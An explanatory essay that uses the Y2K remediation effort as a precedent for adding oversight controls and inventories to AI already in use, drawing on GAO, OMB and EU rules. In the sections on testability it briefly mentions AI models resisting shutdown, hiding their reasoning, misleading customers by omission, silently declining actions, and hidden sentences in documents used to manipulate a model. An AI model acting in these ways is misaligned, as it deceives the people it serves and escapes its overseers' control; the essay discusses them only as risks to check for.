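# What the Y2K remediation effort suggests about retrofitting safety into deployed AI

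## The Year 2000 problem and AI already in use

The Year 2000 problem, also called Y2K or the Millennium Bug, was a fault in how computers handled dates. For decades programmers had written years with two digits, so that 97 stood for 1997, and programs that used these dates could not tell 2000 from 1900. The fault turned up in business software, desktop computers and the controllers of lifts and factory machinery. Between about 1996 and the end of 1999, governments and companies searched their systems for it, repaired or replaced what they found and tested the results, working to a deadline that nobody could postpone.

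Work of this kind is a retrofit, in which the owner of a system already in use adds a property that the designers left out. Organisations that have built AI models into their software may now face another retrofit. If they connected a model before deciding who would record its actions, who would approve them or who could switch it off, they have to add those arrangements while the software stays in service. The Year 2000 effort is an obvious precedent because it reached nearly every large organisation at once and auditors, legislators and consultants documented so much of it.

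### How the date error works

A woman born in 1965 turns 35 in 2000. A program that uses four-digit years computes her age as 2000 − 1965 = 35, but one that uses two-digit years computes 00 − 65 = −65. If the program checks for impossible ages, it may stop. If it stores ages without a sign, it drops the minus and records 65, so she appears to have reached pension age. This is arguably more dangerous than a crash, because 65 looks like a real age and nobody has a reason to check it. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a similar example in *Social Security Administration*, a report on the agency that pays American pensions. The age of someone born in 1925 could be computed as −25, which would make them ineligible for a pension.

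Programs also sort records by date and compare dates to see whether something has expired, and with two digits the year 00 comes before 99. Martyn Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international Year 2000 consulting, repeats a story in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the retailer Marks & Spencer turned away tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as one in 1900. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) describes the goods as corned beef, gives the year as 1996 and doesn't mention the shop. The details have evidently changed in the retelling, but the mechanism is sound. A system that handles future dates meets the error years before those dates arrive. Thomas notes that failures therefore occurred throughout the 1990s with security passes and library cards that ran past 1999.

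A separate mistake concerned 29 February 2000. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, as 2000 is. Some programmers knew that century years are normally not leap years but did not know about this exception, so they got 2000 wrong. Those who believed that every fourth year is a leap year got it right by accident. Some programmers had also used 99 or 00 as a code, for instance to mark the last record in a file, and those codes now conflicted with real years.

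Storing years as two digits made sense at first because data sat on punched cards with only 80 columns, and the shorter format saved two columns on every date. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998: "It never entered our minds that those programs would have lasted" more than a few years. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in February 1999, explains that the change was slow even after memory became cheap because new software still had to exchange data with old software, and supporting both formats took extra work.

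Owners had to look for the error in three kinds of system. The first was in-house code, which an organisation's own staff had written, often decades earlier and often in the business programming language COBOL. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, told a Columbia Engineering oral history of the period that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs. Each program's output was the next one's input, so anyone who widened the year field in one program also had to widen it in the programs connected to it, and eventually in a supplier's.

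GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, warned that most vendors of packaged software did not disclose their source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A buyer could test such a product and read its warranty, but could not inspect or correct the program. Microsoft's Windows 95 was among the products that mishandled the new century. Personal computers had a further problem because the battery-powered clock in many of them advanced only the last two digits of the year, and the century was stored in a separate memory location that normally held 19.

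Embedded chips were small processors inside equipment that few people thought of as computers. Lifts, for example, kept dates for maintenance and alarms, and managers at Heathrow told Thomas that they would have to close the airport if the lifts failed. Nobody knew how many such devices would go wrong. Thomas cites a British government report that put the number of embedded systems in the world at around 7 billion in 1996, and research from 1997 in which about 5% of embedded systems failed compliance tests, with rates of 50 to 80% among the more sophisticated ones. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that the predicted failure rate for embedded chips fell from 2–3% in late 1998 and early 1999 to 0.001% by the last quarter of 1999. The British and American figures do not measure quite the same thing, since one system may contain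 many chips and most of them may never handle a date. But the American projection alone fell at least two-thousandfold in about a year, and most of the planning had to rely on the earlier numbers.

### Who raised the alarm, and when governments acted

Programmers knew about the error long before anyone paid to fix it. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, noticed it in 1958 and spent years trying to interest manufacturers and governments. De Jager raised it with his manager at IBM in 1978 and was told that somebody would fix it in time. His article "Doomsday 2000", which the trade magazine *Computerworld* ran in 1993, was by his own account the one that got everyone's attention. But awareness among technical staff was not enough to get most organisations to audit their systems fully. A May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, which Thomas quotes from a parliamentary briefing, found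 that 70% of IT managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem, and that 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

In the United States, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study for Congress in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge. GAO designated the Year 2000 problem a high-risk area in February 1997 to draw attention to it. In November of that year, Senator Robert Bennett called for a Year 2000 "czar". Three months later, according to the Senate committee, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order, with John Koskinen as chair.

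According to The IT Law Wiki, the Council had three duties: to see that federal systems were ready, to coordinate with the outside partners (mainly the states) whose systems exchanged data with federal ones, and to press businesses and other governments to act. For the third duty, it set up more than 20 working groups, one for each sector of the economy. A federal agency chaired each group, and trade associations took part. The Council closed on 31 March 2000.

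Britain instead set up Action 2000, a company that the state sponsored but did not run as a department. The new Labour government created it in September 1997 to work alongside Taskforce 2000, an industry initiative that had been raising awareness since 1996. Ministers thought businesses would sooner take advice from a body independent of both government and the computer industry. The telecommunications regulator Don Cruickshank became Action 2000's chairman, and its budget rose from £1 million to £17 million. It started with small and medium-sized firms. In 1998 its remit grew to cover essential services, after consultants had mapped 58 processes on which the country depended, from supplying electricity to collecting tax. Action 2000 then coordinated checks on the readiness of each process.

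The Council and Action 2000 could bring organisations together, publish information and persuade others to act, but they did not repair other organisations' computers. The National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) states explicitly that primary responsibility stayed with the individual companies, departments and regulators.

Most other countries started later. The United Nations held its first meeting on the subject in December 1998, with delegates from about 120 countries. Koskinen told Congress that "probably half" of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had a serious national programme. Between the two meetings, an International Y2K Cooperation Center had opened with World Bank money to pass on what the early starters had learned.

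### The five phases of the work

GAO's 1997 guide divided a Year 2000 programme into five phases, with programme management running alongside:

- **Awareness:** define the problem, win the support of senior executives and appoint a team.
- **Assessment:** list the systems, link each to the business activity it supports and decide the order of repair.
- **Renovation:** convert, replace or retire the systems and adjust the connections between them.
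- **Validation:** test the changed systems, separately and together.
- **Implementation:** put the tested systems into service and carry out contingency plans where necessary.

The goal was Year 2000 compliance, roughly the ability to process dates correctly before and after the century change. GAO did not consider this technically hard, but it worried about the size of the job, which for many agencies would be the largest their computing staff had ever managed. Companies followed much the same sequence of steps under other names; Thomas lists inventory, evaluation, remediation, implementation and asset management.

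### What the work cost

No one kept a common record of the spending. The Senate committee's final report collected several American estimates, some from the market-research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation. *Year 2000*, a briefing written before the date change, reported forecasts for Britain ranging from £10 billion to £31 billion and called the lower figure completely inadequate.

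| Who made or gave the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Department of Commerce | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
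| Peter de Jager | World | $300–400 billion |
| Thomas | World | $300–500 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| British departments and agencies | UK central government | £434 million |
| Robin Guenier, head of Taskforce 2000 | United Kingdom (forecast) | £31 billion |

The highest figure for the United States is more than twice the lowest, and there are good reasons to doubt the precision of all the estimates. Many organisations estimated their costs by counting lines of code and allowing about a dollar a line. According to Thomas, the actual cost eventually fell to a few pennies a line as automated tools improved, so totals based on the dollar rule could be much too high. But the National Audit Office found that some British departments left out the cost of their own staff and that others counted the IT section but not the users, and it concluded that £434 million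 was probably too low. It was also unclear how to count a computer that its owner would have replaced in 2001 anyway. Thomas himself describes the worldwide range as "not well evidenced".

These numbers support only about an order of magnitude for the total cost, which was some hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, a large share of it American. Whether the money was well spent is a separate dispute. An earlier report of the Senate committee gave a larger figure, up to $1 trillion, but that was a projection of legal liability and should not be counted as a repair cost.

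### How AI sits inside other software

A manager could apply GAO's five phases to AI, since none of them is specific to dates. The difficulty begins with assessment, because AI often arrives as part of something else. An AI integration, meaning an AI model connected to other software or to a work process, takes at least four common forms.

One is a call to a hosted model, which runs on the computers of the company that made it. Suppose an insurer's claims program sends the text of each incoming letter to such a model over the internet and files the letter under the category it gets back. The insurer's programmers wrote the few lines that make the call, but they have no copy of the model, and its maker can change or withdraw it.

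A vendor can add an AI feature to a product without any programming by the customer. For example, an update to the video meeting software a firm has used for years may add automatic summaries, which an administrator then switches on. A model now processes what people say in meetings, although the firm never set out to buy an AI system and its purchasing records may show only a contract renewal.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Many agents have their own credentials, the passwords or keys that a computer system uses to recognise a user. A coding agent, for instance, may have an account in a company's software repository, where it reads a fault report, edits the program, runs the tests and submits the change under its own name. How much harm the agent could do by mistake depends largely on what its account can access.

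Finally, a model may run inside a device. A security camera that recognises people with a model on its own chip can do so without a network connection, so there may be no central record of what it recognised, and a correction takes effect only when someone installs it on the camera.

Three of these forms have rough counterparts in the Year 2000 work. Calls to hosted models are scattered through in-house code, vendor features come with packaged software, and the camera is a later version of the embedded chip. The agent has no close counterpart, because repair teams in 1999 dealt with programs that miscalculated, and they didn't have to plan for software that chooses its own next step.

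Responsibility for an integration may lie with several companies. The provider makes the model, the vendor sells a product that contains it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the product. In the meeting-summary example, the employer is the deployer, the video product's maker is the vendor, and the provider may be a company with which the employer has no contract. One company can fill more than one role, as Google does by making models and selling office software that contains them.

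What a deployer would be adding in a retrofit is a set of oversight controls, the means by which people can see what an AI integration does and intervene:

- Activity logs record what went into the model, what came out and what actions followed.
- Limits on permissions confine the model to the data and functions that its task requires.
- Human approval holds back an action, such as a payment, until a person has accepted it.
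- A working way to stop the system lets staff switch it off without bringing down everything that depends on it.
- Monitoring means that someone, or some other program, examines the activity for signs of trouble while the system runs.
- Incident reporting passes news of a failure to the people who can act on it, who may work for the vendor or the provider.

The deployer can install some of these alone, such as limits on what a coding agent's account can reach. For the meeting summaries, the deployer depends on the vendor, who may not supply a usable log.

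## Deciding what counts as fixed

GAO's guide lists 17 tasks for the assessment phase, and the first is to define Year 2000 compliance. GAO doesn't explain the order, but the later tasks depend on the definition. Staff need it to identify the affected systems, and testers need it to know the right output before running a test.

Customers and suppliers also needed to agree on what "compliant" meant. Suppose a payroll product stored years as two digits and treated 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050. Its maker could honestly call it compliant because its calculations were correct. A customer who took compliance to mean four-digit years would call it broken, especially if the product sent "05" to a pension system that read it as 1905.

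### Three definitions of compliance

GAO defined a compliant system as one that accurately processes date data "from, into, and between" the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, including leap years. A tester can turn this definition into specific checks. A 60-day loan made on 1 December 1999 must fall due on 30 January 2000. An invoice from 31 December 1999 must sort ahead of one from the next day. February 2000 must have 29 days. The tester can work out each answer on paper beforehand, then check whether the program produces it.

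The British Standards Institution's *A Definition of Year 2000 Conformity Requirements*, which also had the reference number DISC PD2000-1, went into more detail. A committee wrote it with help from organisations such as BT, the National Health Service and National Westminster Bank. It has four rules, and each suggests its own test:

- No current date may interrupt the system. A tester sets the clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watches whether the system keeps working.
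- Functions that use dates must behave consistently before, during and after 2000. The tester runs the same calculation in all three periods and compares the results. The notes to this rule also ban the use of year values as codes.
- Every date that a system stores or exchanges must state its century, or the system must have an unambiguous rule for inferring it. The tester inspects the file layouts and the rule.
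- The system must recognise 2000 as a leap year. The tester enters 29 February 2000.

The rule on centuries settles the payroll dispute. It allows two-digit years, but every system that uses the date must infer the same century, so the product passes only if the pension system also reads 05 as 2005.

Suppliers could answer the rules one at a time. The makers of FlagShip, a database programming tool, copied the British text onto their website in 1998 and wrote a reply under each rule. Most replies said "fully conformant". But under the rule on centuries, they wrote that older releases placed two-digit years in the 1900s by default, so programmers had to change a setting or upgrade. Their reply on interruptions relied on the underlying computer supplying the correct date. A one-line promise of compliance would have hidden both points. The British Standards Institution warned buyers to distinguish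 a supplier's claim of conformity from its ability to demonstrate it.

A written definition also gave buyers some protection against sales tactics. Thomas recalls that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, to force customers to upgrade. Such equipment met the definition, because a device that handles no dates cannot break any of the four rules.

In the United States, the definition became a condition of sale. According to Route Fifty's *Final 2000 regs are out* (1997), vendors and the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, agreed on warranty wording in September 1996. Nextgov's *FAR interim rule spells out Year 2000 compliance* (1997) quotes Laurence Wolfe, an agency official, calling it "the first standard definition" of compliance. By January 1997, the government had added a version to the Federal Acquisition Regulation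 (FAR), its purchasing rulebook.

The clause, FAR 39.106, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisition of Information Technology* (1998). It covered technology that would have to process dates after 1999. Agencies had to require sellers either to supply technology that was already compliant or to upgrade it by the end of 1999, or earlier if it would have to process those dates earlier. A compliant product had to process dates and times accurately, as long as the products it worked with exchanged dates with it properly.

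Under that proviso, a seller whose product received correct dates but processed them wrongly could not blame someone else's product. The seller also could not argue that the agency should have caught the error. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Year 2000 Compliance* (1997) said that agencies were expected to test, but that a lack of testing did not excuse a failure.

Each of these texts drew objections. Nextgov's *FAR rule includes time fields* (1997) reports vendors' complaints that covering times as well as dates widened the American definition unnecessarily. In Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, the minister Barbara Roche explains that the British document was not strictly a standard and was under review after telecommunications companies questioned its interpretation. These disputes were about scope and wording, and nobody disagreed about which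 day followed 31 December 1999.

### Four conditions that made compliance definable

A few sentences were enough to define what counted as fixed for Y2K because there was one known defect with one known trigger, people agreed on the correct answer, and repairs lasted. These conditions hold much less well for AI models.

"One known defect" is a slight simplification. Thomas counts five related problems, including faulty clocks in personal computers and factory controllers. One version of personal computer start-up software, from 1994 and 1995, accepted only dates between 1994 and 1999 and reset the clock to 1994 if it found any other. But all of these faults concerned dates, so repair teams knew what to look for. A team examining an AI integration has no such common feature to guide it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for American federal agencies, lists seven sources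 of AI risk in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21. They range from inaccurate output to deliberate manipulation of the system's inputs, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

A short list of dates could trigger Y2K failures, and a tester could set a clock to each one. Thomas describes an aluminium plant that shut down on 31 December 1996 because its control program had not allowed for a 366th day. Under the British definition, organisations were therefore invited to add tests for their own critical dates. With a language model, the trigger may be an unusual phrase, a sentence hidden in an attached document or something a customer wrote ten messages earlier. Testers can try many of these, but they can't list them all, and an attacker may be looking for one they missed.

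The calendar gave Y2K teams an agreed correct answer to test against. Some AI tasks also have one. If a model copies the total from an invoice, anyone can compare the two numbers. But suppose a parcel arrives two days late and undamaged, the customer asks for a refund, and a model has to decide whether to give it. Two experienced managers may disagree, and until the company settles its policy, a tester has nothing to compare the model's decision with.

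A repaired program that calculated an age correctly in 1999 would go on doing so unless somebody changed it or something it relied on. The US government deleted both the definition and FAR 39.106 in 2014 because all the issues had been resolved (Federal Register, 2014). Some repairs will eventually fail. A program that reads the two-digit years 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 will misread 2051 as 1951, but its programmers can know that date in advance. The deployer of a hosted model, however, may get no warning before the provider changes it.

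OMB calls an update to an AI system, or a change in how an agency uses it, a "significant modification" if it alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Agencies have to plan for reassessment after such a modification.

### Controls around the model and the behaviour of the model

The four conditions give a different result for oversight controls. A missing log is a single, recognisable defect. A checker can test a stop control by triggering it, and the owners can agree beforehand on what must happen when it is triggered. Controls can break later, for example when a vendor's update changes what the log records, but the original test will still detect the fault.

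This distinction matters for a common argument against the Year 2000 comparison. *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (2026), a blog post by a writer named Bryan, points out that programmers knew how to fix the date error, whereas AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has no equivalent patch. That is true of the behaviour of models, but much of a retrofit consists of adding logs, limits and stops around a model, which engineers know how to build.

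Honesty is hard to specify completely. A tester can ask an AI sales assistant whether a coat is waterproof and mark a false answer as a failure. But the assistant could also mislead by saying, truthfully, that the coat has kept many customers dry, and leaving out that its seams leak in heavy rain. A rule against omitting important facts would cover this case, but someone would still have to decide which facts are important in every other conversation. Testers can sample conversations to estimate how often the assistant misleads people, but they have no complete specification to check it against, and the estimate may not hold for a new version of the model.

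The line between a control and the model's behaviour depends partly on the design. If staff stop an agent by cancelling its credentials, the stop works whatever the model does next, as long as the agent has no other access. An instruction telling the model to stop works only if the model follows it.

### What current rules require

M-25-21 applies its strictest requirements to high-impact AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For these uses, OMB sets seven minimum practices:

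1. Test the AI before deployment, if necessary by querying the service and observing its output.
2. Complete an impact assessment. An independent reviewer must examine it, and the person accepting the risk must sign it.
3. Monitor the AI in use for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
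7. Take feedback from users and the public.

An agency that cannot follow these practices must safely stop using the AI function. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

Some of the seven leave little room for doubt, since a checker can establish whether the assessment is signed and whether the reviewer worked on the system. But the memorandum also requires "suitable" oversight and "sufficient" training without defining the point at which an agency fails. The wording is vague because the memorandum covers medical devices, benefit claims and traffic control, and one threshold would hardly fit all of them. Each agency will have to set its own, much as users of the British date rules could specify their own range of dates.

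*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces M-25-21 and the Biden administration's earlier memorandum to a decade of advocacy, so the wording isn't a hurried first attempt either. By contrast, the Year 2000 definition took about four months to go from agreed warranty wording to federal purchasing rules.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Commission's *Article 14* is mostly about design. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system before it goes on the market or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. That is easier for a new product than for one that customers have already connected to their other software.

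The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

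Microsoft has taken a different approach by writing requirements for the model itself. In September, its AI division published a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026), which should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

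| Requirement | Source | Testable as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review and a signature on the impact assessment | M-25-21 | Yes, from the documents |
| Timely human review for people affected | M-25-21 | Partly: a checker can try the process, but "timely" has no limit |
| Suitable human oversight | M-25-21 | No |
| Two people confirm a biometric match | Article 14 | Mostly: a checker can count the confirmations, but someone must define "competence" |
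| A stop that leaves the system in a safe state | Article 14 | Yes, once someone defines the safe state |
| Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Article 14 | No: training records show attendance, not awareness |
| The model does not resist shutdown | Microsoft's draft | A test can prove a breach but not compliance |
| The model does not hide its reasoning | Microsoft's draft | No general test: the checker would need another way to know the reasoning |

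The two requirements about stopping need different evidence. For Article 14, a checker can use the stop and see whether the system halts. For Microsoft's draft, one case of resistance would show a breach, but a thousand shutdowns without resistance would show only that the model did not resist in those thousand situations. Microsoft appears to recognise the difficulty. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company assesses its most advanced models for risks including loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

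### An example: overseeing a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and sends refunds through the payment system. The shop's policy is that "a human oversees this customer-refund agent". A manager who glances at a weekly total could claim to satisfy that. The shop could replace the sentence with five requirements that a checker can pass or fail:

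1. Every refund in the payment system has a log entry showing the customer's message, the order and the amount. The checker takes one day's refunds and looks for each entry.
2. The agent's account cannot refund more than the customer paid or send the money to a different card. The checker tries both from that account, and the payment system must reject them.
3. No refund above £100 goes out until a named employee approves it. The checker requests one for £101, leaves it unapproved for a day and confirms that no money has moved.
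4. A supervisor can block all further refunds by the agent within one minute, while staff can still issue refunds themselves. The checker tries this halfway through a batch.
5. If the agent issues more than 200 refunds in an hour, the supervisor receives an alert and records a response within 15 minutes. The checker simulates the surge on a test copy.

The shop chose these figures, and another shop might choose differently. Once the figures are written down, two checkers should reach the same verdict. But they would be checking only that the controls work, so an employee who approved every large refund without reading it would still satisfy the third requirement.

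If the agent wrongly tells some customers that the return period has expired, and they give up, all five requirements would miss the error. The agent has sent no money, so there is no refund to log, limit or approve. The alert counts only refunds sent, and the supervisor has no reason to use the stop. OMB recognises this type of risk in M-25-21, citing an AI application that "silently declines to take an action".

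The shop could also log refusals and have an employee review 50 of them each week. A checker could confirm that the reviews took place, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether the agent had treated each customer fairly. The shop would need to keep sampling, because the next version of the model might handle the same complaints differently.

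## Finding every affected system

The shop in the refund example knew it had a refund agent. But a large organisation may not know about all its AI integrations, just as most large organisations in 1996 could not have named all their computer systems. Before anyone can repair a date or add a log, someone has to make an inventory of the systems, with their owners, functions, suppliers and connections.

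### From business processes to a list of systems

GAO told agencies to identify their core business areas and the processes within them, judge how serious a failure of each would be, and then list the systems behind each process. For disability payments to veterans, for example, a team would ask the staff what happened between a claim and a payment, and write down every system involved: the database of claimants, the program that calculated the award, the cheque printer, and the file that went to the bank. A list that started from the agency's computers might have included all of these without showing that a veteran's payment depended on every one of them.

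The team then recorded the same details about each system. The table gives the main fields, with a rough counterpart for an AI integration.

| Field | Why a Year 2000 team needed it | Counterpart for an AI integration |
|---|---|---|
| Business area or process | To know what would stop if the system failed | The same |
| Owner | To have someone who could answer questions and agree to changes | The employee who answers for the integration and may switch it off |
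| Hardware platform, operating system and database | To check each for date faults of its own | The model, its version and the company that runs it |
| Programming language | To choose programmers and repair tools | The form of the connection, such as a call in code, a vendor feature or an agent |
| Interfaces inside and outside the organisation | To find other systems that a new date format would affect | The data the model can read, the actions it can take and the credentials it uses |
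| Source code and documentation | To know whether a repair was possible | The logs and settings that the vendor or provider makes available |

A program can keep running for years after its owner has lost its source code. GAO told agencies to mark such systems as non-repairable. To account for interfaces, an agency's team also had to model which systems depended on which and notify everyone outside the agency who exchanged data with it.

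Some vulnerable equipment had never belonged to the computing department. GAO asked for a separate search and repair plan for telephone and network switches and the systems that run buildings. These were easy to overlook because a facilities manager might have bought a door-entry system ten years earlier and never mentioned it to the computing staff. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher who sat on Cambridge University's Year 2000 committee, reports in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that the university searched its departments and found two building access systems and three intruder alarms that it had to replace.

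This work took longer than planned. By the end of August 1997, only half of the 24 largest federal departments and agencies had completed the assessment phase, which includes the inventory. The other half accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

### How accurate the Year 2000 lists were

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report on the lessons of the Y2K remediation effort, cites the chair of the President's Council as saying that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before the Year 2000 problem.

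The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had particular trouble completing its inventory. It planned to finish by 31 May 1997 but did not appoint a manager for the whole programme until that July. According to GAO's *FAA Computer Systems* (1998), the inventory was still missing some systems in November, as well as some support software, telecommunications equipment, desktop computers and firmware (software stored permanently inside a device).

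The FAA counted 619 systems on 15 November and 741 on 29 December, an increase of about a fifth in six weeks. The number it considered mission-critical, meaning the agency could not do its core work without them, rose from 329 to 420. An official then said the list of systems was finished, although other items were still to come. The FAA had estimated that its whole programme would cost $246 million, but GAO did not trust that figure because nobody yet knew how much needed repair.

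A year later the list was in better shape. Route Fifty's *Database helps agency supply answers on date code progress* (1998) describes a single table with 645 rows, one for each system, and 60 columns, or 38,700 cells to keep up to date. A manager from the FAA's main contractor said the team had stuck to one table because so much kept changing. The total number of systems had dropped by 96 since December 1997, while the number of mission-critical systems had barely changed. Merged entries and retired systems could account for the drop, but two careful teams can also count the same equipment differently.

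Cambridge had a different problem, because it relied on its departments to describe their own equipment. In July 1998 the university briefed representatives from all of its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. Over the following months, their Year 2000 officers listed their systems, identified the critical ones and either tested each or asked its supplier about it. The returns came back in early 1999, and a single page of one listed the same model of spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a sample absorbs, once as compliant and once as awaiting a call from the manufacturer.

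Anderson attributes most of the errors he identified to opportunism. Some departments said they needed to replace PC models that others planned to keep by resetting the date on 5 January. One department asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom. He concluded that the returns erred on the side of caution. That conclusion is reasonable for this type of error, because a department that hoped for new equipment had a reason to list too much. The central administration could catch the excess by comparing returns, but this would not have revealed an instrument that every department forgot.

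Several agencies found their lists useful after the date had passed. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it could now see, for the first time, which part of the organisation held which hardware, software and licences. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had a record of how its systems connected with each other and with outside partners, and had already used it for several other projects. GAO did not check the agencies' accounts, but they are easy to believe because a list of what an agency owns and what it connects to is useful for more than fixing dates.

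### What current AI inventories contain

American federal agencies have to list their AI every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks for "use cases", specific scenarios in which an agency uses AI in its work. Agencies must include AI still in development and AI inside another product, whoever built it. If they are unsure whether to include a use case, they should list it. The main exceptions are national security systems, intelligence agencies and some research. The Department of Defense does not have to submit an inventory.

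OMB provides 32 possible fields, nine of which apply only to high-impact AI already in use. The fields include the AI's purpose, its vendor, its stage of development and whether it has a fail-safe. But OMB doesn't ask which other systems the AI can read or change, which version of a model it uses or who can stop it, so someone planning to limit an agent's permissions would have to collect the most useful information separately.

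OMB also decided that listing every instance of AI in ordinary commercial software was impractical. Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, including meeting summaries, email sorting and writing code, provided the use is not high-impact. The Small Business Administration's consolidated list, for instance, contains estimated numbers of licences for each category, according to SBA's *AI inventory* (2026). Collective reporting saves a great deal of paperwork, but it treats an email sorter and a coding tool the same way, even though a coding agent may be able to change the agency's software.

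The latest published inventory lists 3,611 federal AI use cases at 56 agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026) reports that 1,818 of them, about half, were deployed or in a pilot.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth was new AI and how much was better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied the figures at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA listed 425 uses, apparently up from about 18 the year before, which accounts for more than a fifth of the increase. More agencies are also taking part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies that submitted use cases for 2025, fewer than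 the official 56 but nearly twice the 21 it counts for 2023.

Some agencies were late to publish their AI inventories. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

GAO has audited these lists in detail twice. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 agencies' lists had gaps or errors, and two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI.

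GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) closely examines one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS had 126 active AI uses on its internal list in June 2025, compared with 10 on the first list it published in 2022. The public sees a shorter list because agencies can withhold sensitive uses and some research. In December 2024, the IRS published 49 uses while its internal list had 107.

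GAO found three kinds of fault in the internal list:

- **Poor entries.** Sixty-two entries had at least one defect. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development.
- **Late entries.** The IRS had begun 43 uses before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. It started work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 and listed it in June 2025.
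- **Missing entries.** The IRS had left out AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, as well as several tools with which criminal investigators gathered information online.

The IRS and GAO also disagreed about what to count. The IRS had built a model to choose tax returns for research audits, then begun using it to select returns for ordinary audits in two other units, and it listed all three uses as one entry. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. The IRS replied that the uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument if the list is to support a retrofit, since the three uses may need different people to approve their results.

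The lack of staff made all this worse. The team that maintained the list lost over three-quarters of its members in 2025 and stopped reviewing entries for quality. It also began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, on the grounds that a partial entry was better than none. That seems the right choice for such a small team, because even a partial entry gives someone a contact to telephone later.

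Britain publishes less, and for a narrower purpose. Government departments and some other public bodies have to complete a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for any algorithmic tool that significantly influences public decisions or deals directly with the public. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old.

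Later totals are inconsistent. Written answers to Parliament put the number at over 70 in July (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*) and over 36 in November (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, puts it at 125 in 2026. The November figure is probably an old one that somebody reused.

The same article reports that the government met its commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all identified tools in its main departments that were within the scope of the standard as of March that year. Because the commitment covers only identified tools, a department can meet it without finding any others. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, acknowledges that no single mandatory process counts every AI tool in use. The government enforces the standard mainly through spending controls, which require a team to promise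 to publish a record before it receives money for a tool. These controls don't catch a feature that arrives in a free update, because the team doesn't need to request money for it.

Financial firms in the European Union have to keep a broader list. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires each firm to submit a register of all its contracts for technology services from outside suppliers. *DORA Register of Information* (2025), from AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, describes the register as one of its members' main difficulties because it has so many fields.

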